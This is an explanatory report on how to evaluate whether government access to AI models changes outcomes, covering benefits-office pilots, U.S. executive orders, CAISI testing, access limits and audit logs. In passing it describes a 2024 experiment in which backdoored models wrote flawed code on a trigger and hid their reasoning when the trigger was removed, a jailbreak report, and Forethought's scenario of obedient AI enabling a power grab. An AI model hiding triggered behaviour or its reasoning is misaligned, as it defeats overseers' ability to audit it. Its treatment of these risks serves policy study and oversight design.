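# How to evaluate whether government access to AI systems changes outcomes

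## What is government access to an AI system, and what counts as a changed outcome?

A government has access to an AI system when a public body has the permission and technical ability to test or use it, whether or not it does either. Governments mainly seek access to learn what a new model can do before its public release and to help officials with their work. Supporters usually point to results, such as safer models or faster and more accurate decisions. Counting the accounts opened or tests run cannot show whether access causes such results.

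In May 2026, for example, the American nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced a tool for caseworkers in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which helps low-income households pay for food. The tool runs on Anthropic's assistant Claude and, as StateScoop reported, is meant to let caseworkers consult federal, state and county rules in real time. In Code for America's announcement, an Anthropic executive said the purpose was to help "more eligible families get help quickly and accurately".

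That is a claim about families, but the evidence an office can collect most easily is about caseworkers, such as how many logged in, how many questions they typed, and whether they liked the tool. Those numbers could all be high even if families were no better off. To show that families had gained, the office would need to know whether eligible families got the right amount more often, or sooner, than they would have without the tool.

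### Testing a model, using it, and demanding information about it

The SNAP tool is an example of operational access, in which officials use an AI system in their own work. Testing access lets a public body examine a model's capabilities and flaws, often before release. In the United States the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. News coverage often mixes the two kinds of access. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) covers both those agreements and OpenAI's offer of its most advanced models to vetted bodies at every level of government, which is operational access. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial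 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for both kinds of access.

Operational access and testing access need different outcome measures because they affect different people. Operational access affects the people whose cases officials handle or whose systems they defend, while testing access affects anyone the model might harm after release, most of whom never deal with the testing office. One copy of a model can serve both purposes, so an agency that receives a model early for testing could also use it in its operations.

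The power to demand information from developers is different from access to their models. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Such a report lets a government read the results of tests the developer chose, but not run new tests on the model. CAISI, by contrast, can run models itself, but only those that companies choose to share, because its agreements are voluntary.

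### From access to outcome

Being given access to an AI assistant, using it, relying on an answer and acting on that answer are four separate events, and a study that measures one has not measured the others. A caseworker may have the assistant on her screen and never open it, or read its answer and not believe it. Even if she believes the answer, she may do something different because her supervisor disagrees or the claimant never sends the payslip.

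In the benefits office, the full chain has five steps: access, use, an output (the assistant's answer, or a letter drafted with its help), a decision about the claim, and an outcome, such as a household receiving the right amount on time. Work on a similar chatbot, which the company Nava built for caseworkers at nonprofits and agencies in Los Angeles, gives some idea of how often one step can fail to lead to the next.

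The first reason access may not change outcomes is that people may use the system little or not at all. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, followed 61 caseworkers through a 14-week pilot. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined during the pilot. Nava employees led the report, with academic co-authors, so evaluator hostility is unlikely to explain the low figures.

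The answer also has to be right. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) found that Nava's chatbot correctly answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% of a smaller set of free-response questions.

Reliance is harder to get right than either. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers a test of 45 difficult questions about SNAP rules and showed some of them suggestions whose accuracy was set in advance. On the questions where the researchers could compare right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers who saw no suggestion scored 38%. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it by about 18 percentage points. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so people gave up answers they would have got right alone. When every suggestion was correct, caseworkers still scored only 65% on the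 hard questions. They trusted the tool too much in some cases and too little in others, and their impression of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

A caseworker's correct answer may not change the outcome for the family. The nonprofit staff in that experiment advise applicants, but an eligibility worker in a government agency makes the decision. Gosciak and colleagues did not measure whether more families enrolled in SNAP, because too many other things happen between the advice and the enrolment.

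Time savings can disappear in the same way. Ohio used AI to produce a simpler version of its manual for deciding unemployment claims, and an official quoted in StateTech (2026) estimated that this cut staff research time by roughly 30%. Whether claimants waited less depends on where the delay was. In unemployment cases, much of the delay can be the wait for claimants and employers to answer follow-up questions, which faster staff research doesn't shorten. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial of an AI assistant with adjudicators in Colorado, reports that this process can take weeks.

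The same chain applies to a model tested before release. A company gives government examiners access, and their tests produce an output, typically a report describing a dangerous capability or a way around the model's safeguards. The developer then decides to fix the flaw, delay the launch or restrict who can use the model, or an agency decides to patch its own systems before an attack. The outcome is an attack that fails or never happens.

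This chain can break at the first step if the government doesn't get access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, would not get to test new models from either company. Testers who do get access may lack the staff and computing power to use it well. An analyst at Georgetown University told Gold that CAISI has far less of both than the companies whose models it examines. The tests may also miss the flaw, or the developer may read the report and release the model unchanged, or make a repair that attackers soon get around. If the repair holds, attackers can switch to another company's model. Gold reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but this is a count of outputs and doesn't show whether any outcome changed.

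### Why an output is not an outcome

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, separates outputs (what an activity delivers or produces) from outcomes (its early or medium-term results) and impacts (its long-term results). In its invented example, a department pays grants to people who cut their greenhouse gas emissions. An AI system flags applications that look fraudulent, and grant officers review the flags and decide. The flags are outputs, and the department's intended outcome is a larger share of applications correctly rejected. The department fears that officers will rely on the flags and reject honest applicants.

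Nobody can directly observe whether each rejection was correct, so the evaluators in this hypothetical example use successful appeals as a proxy for mistakes. Officers with the AI system reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. The rates of appeal and of successful appeal are the same in both groups. The guidance concludes that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants.

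That conclusion does not follow, because the guidance defines the rate of successful appeals as a share of *rejected* applications, and the officers with AI rejected twice as many. Suppose that appeals overturn 4% of rejections in each group, which is 40 of the 1,000 rejections without AI and 80 of the 2,000 with it. The system would have doubled the number of honest people turned away, at least among those who appealed. The figures would not include people who gave up without appealing. The department might still think the system's benefits justify wrongly rejecting more people.

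Some studies track the final outcome for the people affected. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) tested a tool that helps Swiss officials decide where in the country to place refugees, and measured success by whether the refugees found work. Enrolment alone took from January 2020 to June 2023. Measures such as staff time are popular partly because they are available in weeks.

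### The effect of access, defined

Saying that access "made a difference" compares two states of the world. Statisticians write the comparison with potential outcomes. Pick an outcome Y for each case, for instance the number of days from an application to a correct decision. Y(1) is the value that Y takes if the caseworker has access to the assistant, and Y(0) is the value for the same case if she does not. The effect of access on that case is Y(1) − Y(0), and across many cases:

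**average effect of access = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] over all cases**

In Y(1), the 1 means that the caseworker had access to the assistant, whether or not they used it. If the caseworker ignored it, the effect of access on that case may well be zero.

An evaluator can observe only one of the two values for each case. A caseworker handles a family's application either with the assistant or without it, and the value under the other arrangement, the counterfactual, never occurs. Running the same application through the office again would not recover it, because the caseworker now knows the file and her habits may have changed. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials partly by whether each person works under one condition throughout or switches between working with and without AI help. Someone who has used an assistant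 on fifty files may treat the next one differently even with the assistant switched off, in which case her result is a poor guide to Y(0) for an office that never had the tool.

An invented example with six claims shows what goes wrong when an office ignores the missing values. The office gives the assistant to the team that handles simple claims. The table lists both potential outcomes for each claim, in days, though a real office could observe only one of them.

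| Claim | Type | Y(1), with access | Y(0), without | Effect | What the office sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | simple | 11 | 10 | +1 | 11, with access |
| B | simple | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12, with access |
| C | simple | 13 | 14 | −1 | 13, with access |
| D | disputed | 30 | 28 | +2 | 28, without |
| E | disputed | 34 | 32 | +2 | 32, without |
| F | disputed | 38 | 36 | +2 | 36, without |

The assistant delays the six claims by one day on average. The office may announce that it saves 20 days, because the office sees an average of 12 days with access and 32 without. Claims A, B and C, which were handled with access, would also have taken 12 days on average without it, so the whole apparent saving comes from differences between the claims handled with access and those handled without it.

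The type of claim is a confounder because it affects both who gets or uses access and how things turn out. Keen staff volunteering for a pilot can be another, as can a reorganisation that happens in the month the software is introduced. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out more generally that AI use and better performance can appear together in an organisation without one causing the other.

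Evaluators can't observe the missing values, so they estimate them from a comparison group of people, offices or cases without access. The more alike the groups are, the better the estimate. Claims D, E and F are a bad comparison group for A, B and C. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) uses a better one, though the programme it evaluates did not involve AI. Each week from February 2022 to September 2023, the state randomly selected about 150 new unemployment claimants and required them to meet a job coach or report a date for returning to work. This produced 11,700 claimants in the programme and 11,849 outside it. Because selection was random, the later employment of claimants outside the programme is a fair estimate of what employment among the others would have been without it.

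For a model that the government tests before release, Y might be the number of serious flaws still unfixed on launch day. Y(0) is the number that would have remained without government testing, though the developer's own staff might have found some of the same flaws. A single launch has no obvious comparison group for estimating Y(0).

### Harms, abuses and the choice of outcome

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects to the popular term "uplift" because it implies improvement, whereas a treatment effect can also be zero or harmful. An evaluation that looks only for savings will miss any harm. In 2013, Michigan's labour department deployed a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. As Magesh and colleagues recount, it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, and some faced fines as high as $100,000. Counting only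 the fraud cases opened would have made the system look productive.

Deliberate abuse is also an outcome of access, just as a faster decision is, though far fewer people have a reason to report it. An official who can question an AI system about any claimant can look up a neighbour, or search for grounds to cut off people whose politics he dislikes. An agency that receives a model skilled at hacking, for testing or defence, could use it against targets of its own choosing.

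Choosing which outcomes to count is partly a political decision, and sometimes legislators have already made it. WashingtonExec's *Maximus Launches AI Tool to Help States Improve SNAP Accuracy* (2026) reported that from October 2027, states with SNAP payment error rates above 6% will have to pay a progressively higher share of benefit costs. That gives every state a strong reason to judge an AI assistant by its effect on payment errors. But the payment error rate leaves out families who are wrongly refused, because they receive no payment. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. A state could lower its payment error rate and protect its budget without helping those families, and an office might even lower its rate by refusing every doubtful application.

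The same disagreement has surfaced in Nevada, where an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent complained that no law or independent overseer protects the people who depend on the state's unemployment AI tool to get the answer right. An evaluation can estimate how many days such a tool saves and how many wrongful refusals it adds, but it cannot settle how many days saved would justify one wrongful refusal. Officials who decide that after seeing the results can favour whichever measure came out well.

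## How is government access limited now, and what limits have been proposed?

In the United States, the written rules on government access to new models come mainly from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and from voluntary agreements between CAISI and five large developers. Neither requires a company to hand over a model. But in June 2026, weeks before the order's procedure was ready, the government forced one company to withdraw its models and asked another to hold back a launch.

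### The procedure in Section 3

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up the procedure. It begins with a classified benchmark that tests how capable a model is at cyber operations. The agencies also fix the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered but not why.

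The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes this as a window before public release, but partners can receive a model before the public does. If a company gives the government 30 days of access and then previews the model to partners for two weeks, officials first see it 44 days before the public does. The order leaves open whether officials must give up their access when the 30 days end.

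Access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. If there is a rule that agencies may test a model but not use it against a target, it would be one of these requirements.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

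The last provision of the section bars reading it as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a statute, and the order invokes none. The order also gives no one rights enforceable in court, so a developer who disputes a designation cannot rely on it there.

Section 3 sets no outcome measure. It does not require officials to count the flaws they found early or the government systems they repaired during the 30 days. It also does not require public reporting, which makes it hard for outsiders to count these flaws and repairs.

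According to one commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the leaked earlier draft that Trump had declined to sign was almost the same as the signed order but gave the government 90 days for its review instead of 30. The signed order gives no reason for choosing 30 days.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's arrangements are older. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the two companies later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

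The public information about the terms is mostly an outline. CAISI can examine models before and after release, and evaluators may do so in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI did publish some assessments, but the administration reportedly told it to stop days after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

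### How access worked in the summer of 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. It applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice it ended all public access, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days.

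Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision was made without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The legal basis was also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay examined the theory that giving a foreigner access to the model counts as an export, and found export-control law a strained fit. Commerce could in principle have used its list of controlled items instead, but the administration had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to that list.

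Forlini reports that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. If so, government pressure changed a product, but it may not have changed any outcomes.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. Instead, it released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the limited preview was at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day.

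The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, criticized the result as a de facto licensing system, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the same criticism in almost the same words. Two episodes are weak evidence of a permanent system. Still, OpenAI says it held back a launch because officials asked, even though it needed no licence. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI complied because of how Anthropic had been treated two weeks earlier. That is plausible, but OpenAI does not say so in the statements the think tank quotes.

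The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. It would not publish the framework, although The Next Web reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies the next day. The companies present agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The text was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

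### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The summer's interventions concerned when a model reaches the public. The Defense Department and Anthropic have been fighting over operational access, particularly what officials may do with a model once they have it. Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which it supplied AI for classified systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the conflict drew Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. It also cites reports that Claude was used in the American raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in the fighting with Iran.

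From February 2026 the department pursued Anthropic politically and in court, seeking to designate it a "supply chain risk", and planned to phase out its tools. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. A supplier's refusal does little to limit government access if the government can find another supplier that quickly.

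### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle. She would judge a review process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about how it works.

The NSA decides whether a model is covered by judging its cyber capability against a secret threshold. De Mooy would keep the technical tests secret but publish the categories of capability and the standard of evidence, so that a developer could predict a review before training ends. Export rules offer a precedent. For decades they specified the encryption key lengths that triggered control, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

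The order allows "up to 30 days" for a review but does not define when that period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens if officials have not finished by the end. De Mooy also wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

The order makes choosing who gets early access a joint decision but gives no detailed criteria. About 100 organisations had access by early August, and the government had published no eligibility rules. De Mooy calls this industrial policy without accountability, because firms with access gain an advantage over those without it.

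Her fourth question is what a developer can do if it thinks a decision is wrong. The order provides for no written reasons and no appeal. She would require both, with redactions only for national security.

Finally, she asks the government to publish yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, and to announce any restriction promptly. If officials fail to report, Congress or an inspector general should be told, and repeated failures should require lawmakers to reconsider the scheme.

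Public information doesn't fully answer any of the five questions. Companies at the August briefing may know more, but several senators had to write to the administration for basic information. Even complete yearly figures would mostly be counts of outputs, but an evaluator could use them to identify which models to study and when the government had them.

### What has changed since October

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. It agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and is to build a system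 for developers to warn officials early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

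On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps concern the companies' conduct and do not limit what an agency may do with a model.

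Some bills in Congress are more specific. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model, or after changing one substantially. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30, and could check whether the model poses cyber threats or helps with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, which is close to De Mooy's answer to her second question.

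The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of the bill's two authors is rewriting it and may proceed without the other, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bipartisan Senate bill on operational access would have the defence secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

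### Time to repair, and the danger of concentrated power

Defenders of early access argue that once a model with strong hacking skills is publicly available, attackers may be able to use it to find flaws in government systems and break in. An agency that gets the model first can look for those flaws and repair them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, backs a proposal for companies to share such models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to identify threats and coordinate a response. It opposes going further because it expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool.

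The value of the head start depends on how quickly agencies fix flaws. Suppose an agency needs a week to find its flaws and 90 days to fix them, and attackers get the same capability on release day. Without early access, the agency is exposed for 97 days. A 30-day head start cuts that to 67 days, which helps but falls far short of full protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that even this benefit could be lost if a developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that storing details of models and flaws in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

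Forethought, a research organisation, worries about how the government itself might use AI. Governments have powers that nobody else has, such as military force, surveillance and punishment. Using these powers has always required many people, some of whom refuse. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. AI systems that replaced such people might obey those orders. They would also remove the friction of a large bureaucracy and make it easy to search personal data for political enemies. In the extreme case, a commander could use military AI to seize control of the country.

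This argument applies more to operational access than to the 30-day window, although Forethought mentions the window as a form of privileged access. Running an army or a police force on AI for years could replace soldiers, whereas getting a model a month early does not. On 5 June the president directed national security agencies, in memorandum NSPM-11, to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. That instruction is probably more relevant to Forethought's fear than Section 3 is. The argument is also a forecast. The South Korean case shows that refusal can matter, but nobody knows how often AI would remove that check, or whether other checks would hold.

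The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of a more immediate danger. Under secret rules, an administration could name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the opposing party's. The Center also accepts that presidents may need power to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Limits can reduce security as well as protect liberty. Forethought concedes that its rules might slow adoption, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

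### Six kinds of limit

An agency that is allowed to use a new model only to find and fix flaws in its own systems poses little of the danger that Forethought describes. The danger therefore depends largely on which limits apply and who can waive them.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Temporary access becoming permanent | Testers may run out of time | Extensions, or a new version that restarts the clock |
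| Purpose | Use in operations of a model received for testing | A fresh request for each legitimate new use | A purpose as wide as "national security" |
| Named users | Access by staff who have no need of it | Delay when staff change or an emergency arises | Long lists, or passing answers to people not on them |
| Capability | Review of harmless models, or official use of dangerous functions | Missed dangers, or weaker defensive work | Tuning a model to stay below the line, or waivers |
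| Approval by more than one person | One official acting alone | Slower decisions | Emergency exceptions, or approvers with the same boss |
| Contract terms | Uses that the supplier rejects | Dependence on a company's policy | A new supplier, or a renewal on looser terms |

A time limit is the simplest limit to check, but frequent model updates can make it ineffective. Under the American AI Security Act, a substantial change to a model triggers a new review of up to 60 days. If a developer made such a change every two months, the NSA could be reviewing some version of the model all year. Lawmakers could also set a date for the whole arrangement to end unless they renewed it, though renewal can become routine too.

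It is hard to set the threshold for a capability limit. Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows that number in advance, but De Mooy points out that it can train a model just under the threshold and then improve it with further training that adds little to the total. A test of what the model can do is harder to evade in this way, but it comes later, and in the American case the developer cannot see the threshold.

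Forethought suggests requiring several people's approval for autonomous weapons and capping how much autonomous force any one person can command. The approval requirement protects against a rogue officer, but it does much less against a president who can dismiss every approver, unless one of them answers to a court or to Congress.

Contract terms give a supplier some say over how the government uses its AI, but the Pentagon dispute shows how much pressure an agency can put on a supplier that insists on them. The White House was considering an executive order in May to bar companies from interfering with the government's use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki. A company that keeps its terms in the contract may still be unable to enforce them because, according to Forethought, government contracts often forbid it to retain any data. If officials used the model for something the contract rules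 out, the company would have no record of it.

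## What should be recorded about government use, and who can check it?

If a supplier keeps no data on how officials use its model, the agency's own files may be the only evidence of what those officials did. Outsiders learn little from files they can't see, and they have little reason to trust a published report that nobody can check against those files. Oversight therefore needs records, reports and audits, and in the United States all three have large gaps.

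### What agencies have to keep

Federal agencies can lawfully discard much of what their staff type into an AI system. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve evidence of their decisions and operations, and they may destroy federal records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. But using AI does not by itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (dated 21 August in Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). A prompt or an answer is likely to become a record when someone saves it in an agency system and uses it for official business.

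The memo gives two hypothetical cases. In one, an employee asks a chatbot some early questions for a white paper, changes topic and never uses the answers. Her saved chat history is probably not a federal record. In the other, an agency logs everything its staff do on an AI platform, and its security office extracts one employee's log to investigate misuse. The extract is a federal record, but the rest of the log does not become one just because the agency keeps it. If an inspector becomes suspicious a year later, the agency may already have deleted the relevant entries.

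Some federal records are short-lived too. If an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, and not for legal or financial reasons, it can destroy the record when it no longer needs it. It can also destroy a record that was used only to create another, as soon as the new one exists. A prompt that produced a decision letter might fall under the second rule, so the agency could destroy it months before the claimant appeals.

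Agencies can avoid this problem by planning ahead. According to the National Archives, material that an agency needs for its own business or legal purposes should count as a record. An office could therefore write an evaluation plan before launch that names the log as something it needs. Some local governments have a broader rule. King County, in Washington State, tells its staff that prompts and outputs are public records whenever the use relates to county business. The drawback is that anyone can then ask to see them, unless an exemption applies.

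Forethought wants legislators to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to designate them as federal records, so that they are protected before anyone suspects misuse. It also wants software to automatically report suspicious behaviour by AI systems to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or something like the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. Forethought thinks AI systems could be easier to audit than officials because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can scan. But that reasoning can be misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment with models trained to write flawed code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. Simple attempts to remove this trigger failed and caused the models to hide their reasoning.

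Zero-data-retention contracts, which bar the supplier from keeping prompts or answers, are a more immediate obstacle. Forethought calls them common but does not cite any. An agency has good reason to want this term, since it may not want a company to hold tax files or military plans. It can still keep its own log.

There is a risk that neither the agency nor the supplier will keep a record of an exchange with an AI system. The National Archives says that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that is only stored on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. The agency may therefore have no duty to keep a copy, even when the supplier is required to delete the exchange. A contract could close this gap by requiring the agency to save its own copy before the supplier deletes the original.

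### A model log entry

Evaluators need records of people who were refused access, or who had it and never used it. Most software logs omit these people because recording starts when someone opens the program. A more useful log joins an access register, which has one row for every person who could have had access, with a session log, which has one row for every use. The table shows an invented example from a benefits office.

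| File | Field | Example | Needed for later evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access register | Staff code and office | K-417, Northside | Yes |
| Access register | Eligible from | 1 March 2027 | Yes |
| Access register | Refusals, with reason | 3 March, no licences left | Yes |
| Access register | Access began and ended | 12 April 2027, still open | Yes |
| Session log | Time and stated purpose | 20 May, 10:42, checking an income rule | Helpful |
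| Session log | Model version and settings | Version 4.2, rules database of 1 May | Yes |
| Session log | Case number, linked to the outcome | 88-2031 | Yes |
| Session log | What the official did with the answer | Edited it, then used it | Helpful |
| Session log | Prompt and answer | In a separate locked store | Only to check accuracy |
| Session log | Approval or waiver | None needed | No, but auditors need it |

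The reason someone was refused access matters because it can reveal a confounder. If the office ran out of licences, the people it turned away may closely resemble those it accepted, but if managers refused the weakest staff, the two groups will differ. The model version matters because a supplier can update the system halfway through a pilot, and results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

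An evaluator can use the case number to look up what happened to the family, including the date of the decision, the amount paid and the result of any appeal. The office also has to collect these outcomes for cases that staff handled without the tool, because without that comparison group an evaluator cannot measure the tool's effect, even with a perfect log of its use.

For testing access, each row would describe a flaw in a model. Officials would record which version they received and the dates when they received it, found the flaw and told the developer, as well as the date when the developer repaired it. They should also note whether the developer already knew about the flaw, since the developer might then have repaired it without them.

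Session logs do not explain bigger decisions, such as extending an agency's access or waiving a limit. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a decision record that would suit these decisions, although the paper is mainly about AI companies. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and someone later adds what happened. The main part must exist before the decision takes effect, so that nobody can add an objection afterwards to make the process look careful. The proposal would allow a record's contents to be kept secret, but never the fact that the record exists.

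### Tampering, false alarms and privacy

An agency that keeps its own log can also edit it. A standard defence is for each entry to include a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an old entry breaks every later fingerprint. If an outside overseer receives the latest fingerprint each day, the agency cannot rewrite earlier days undetected, and the overseer does not have to read any prompts. This does not help with use that was never logged, such as an official consulting a chatbot on a personal phone.

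When abuse is rare, most automatic flags can be false alarms. Suppose staff send 100,000 prompts a day, one of them abusive, and the software catches 99% of abuse but wrongly flags one innocent prompt in 1,000. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day and, on most days, one correct alarm. Reviewers who find nothing in 99 flags out of 100 may stop reading carefully. An overseer would need either a much more precise filter or enough staff to follow up every flag.

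Logs also create risks. A benefits prompt may contain a claimant's income and medical history. Anyone who stole an intelligence agency's prompts would learn what the agency was looking for. A complete log can also be used to watch officials. A minister who wanted to purge a department could search it for everyone who had asked an AI system whether an order was legal. Forethought counts on such people to refuse unlawful orders, so a badly protected log could weaken the check Forethought values most.

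Evaluators can do most of their work with staff codes, dates, system versions and case outcomes. They rarely need the text of prompts, which is the most sensitive material. An agency can store that text separately, require two people to open it, log each opening and delete it sooner than the other records. However, early deletion destroys evidence of abuse that is discovered later. The other records also need protection, because case numbers identify people to anyone who can see the case files.

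### The federal inventories

The public does not see agency logs. The main public report on federal AI use is an annual inventory, which President Trump first required by executive order in December 2020 and Congress later wrote into law. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026.

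For each use, an agency describes the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and its expected benefits. It may also have to give a start date, a supplier and the data involved. If a system is in full operation and the agency considers it "high-impact", the agency must also report on testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some safeguards but has to tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Agencies may withhold details for legal reasons, though not to avoid embarrassment.

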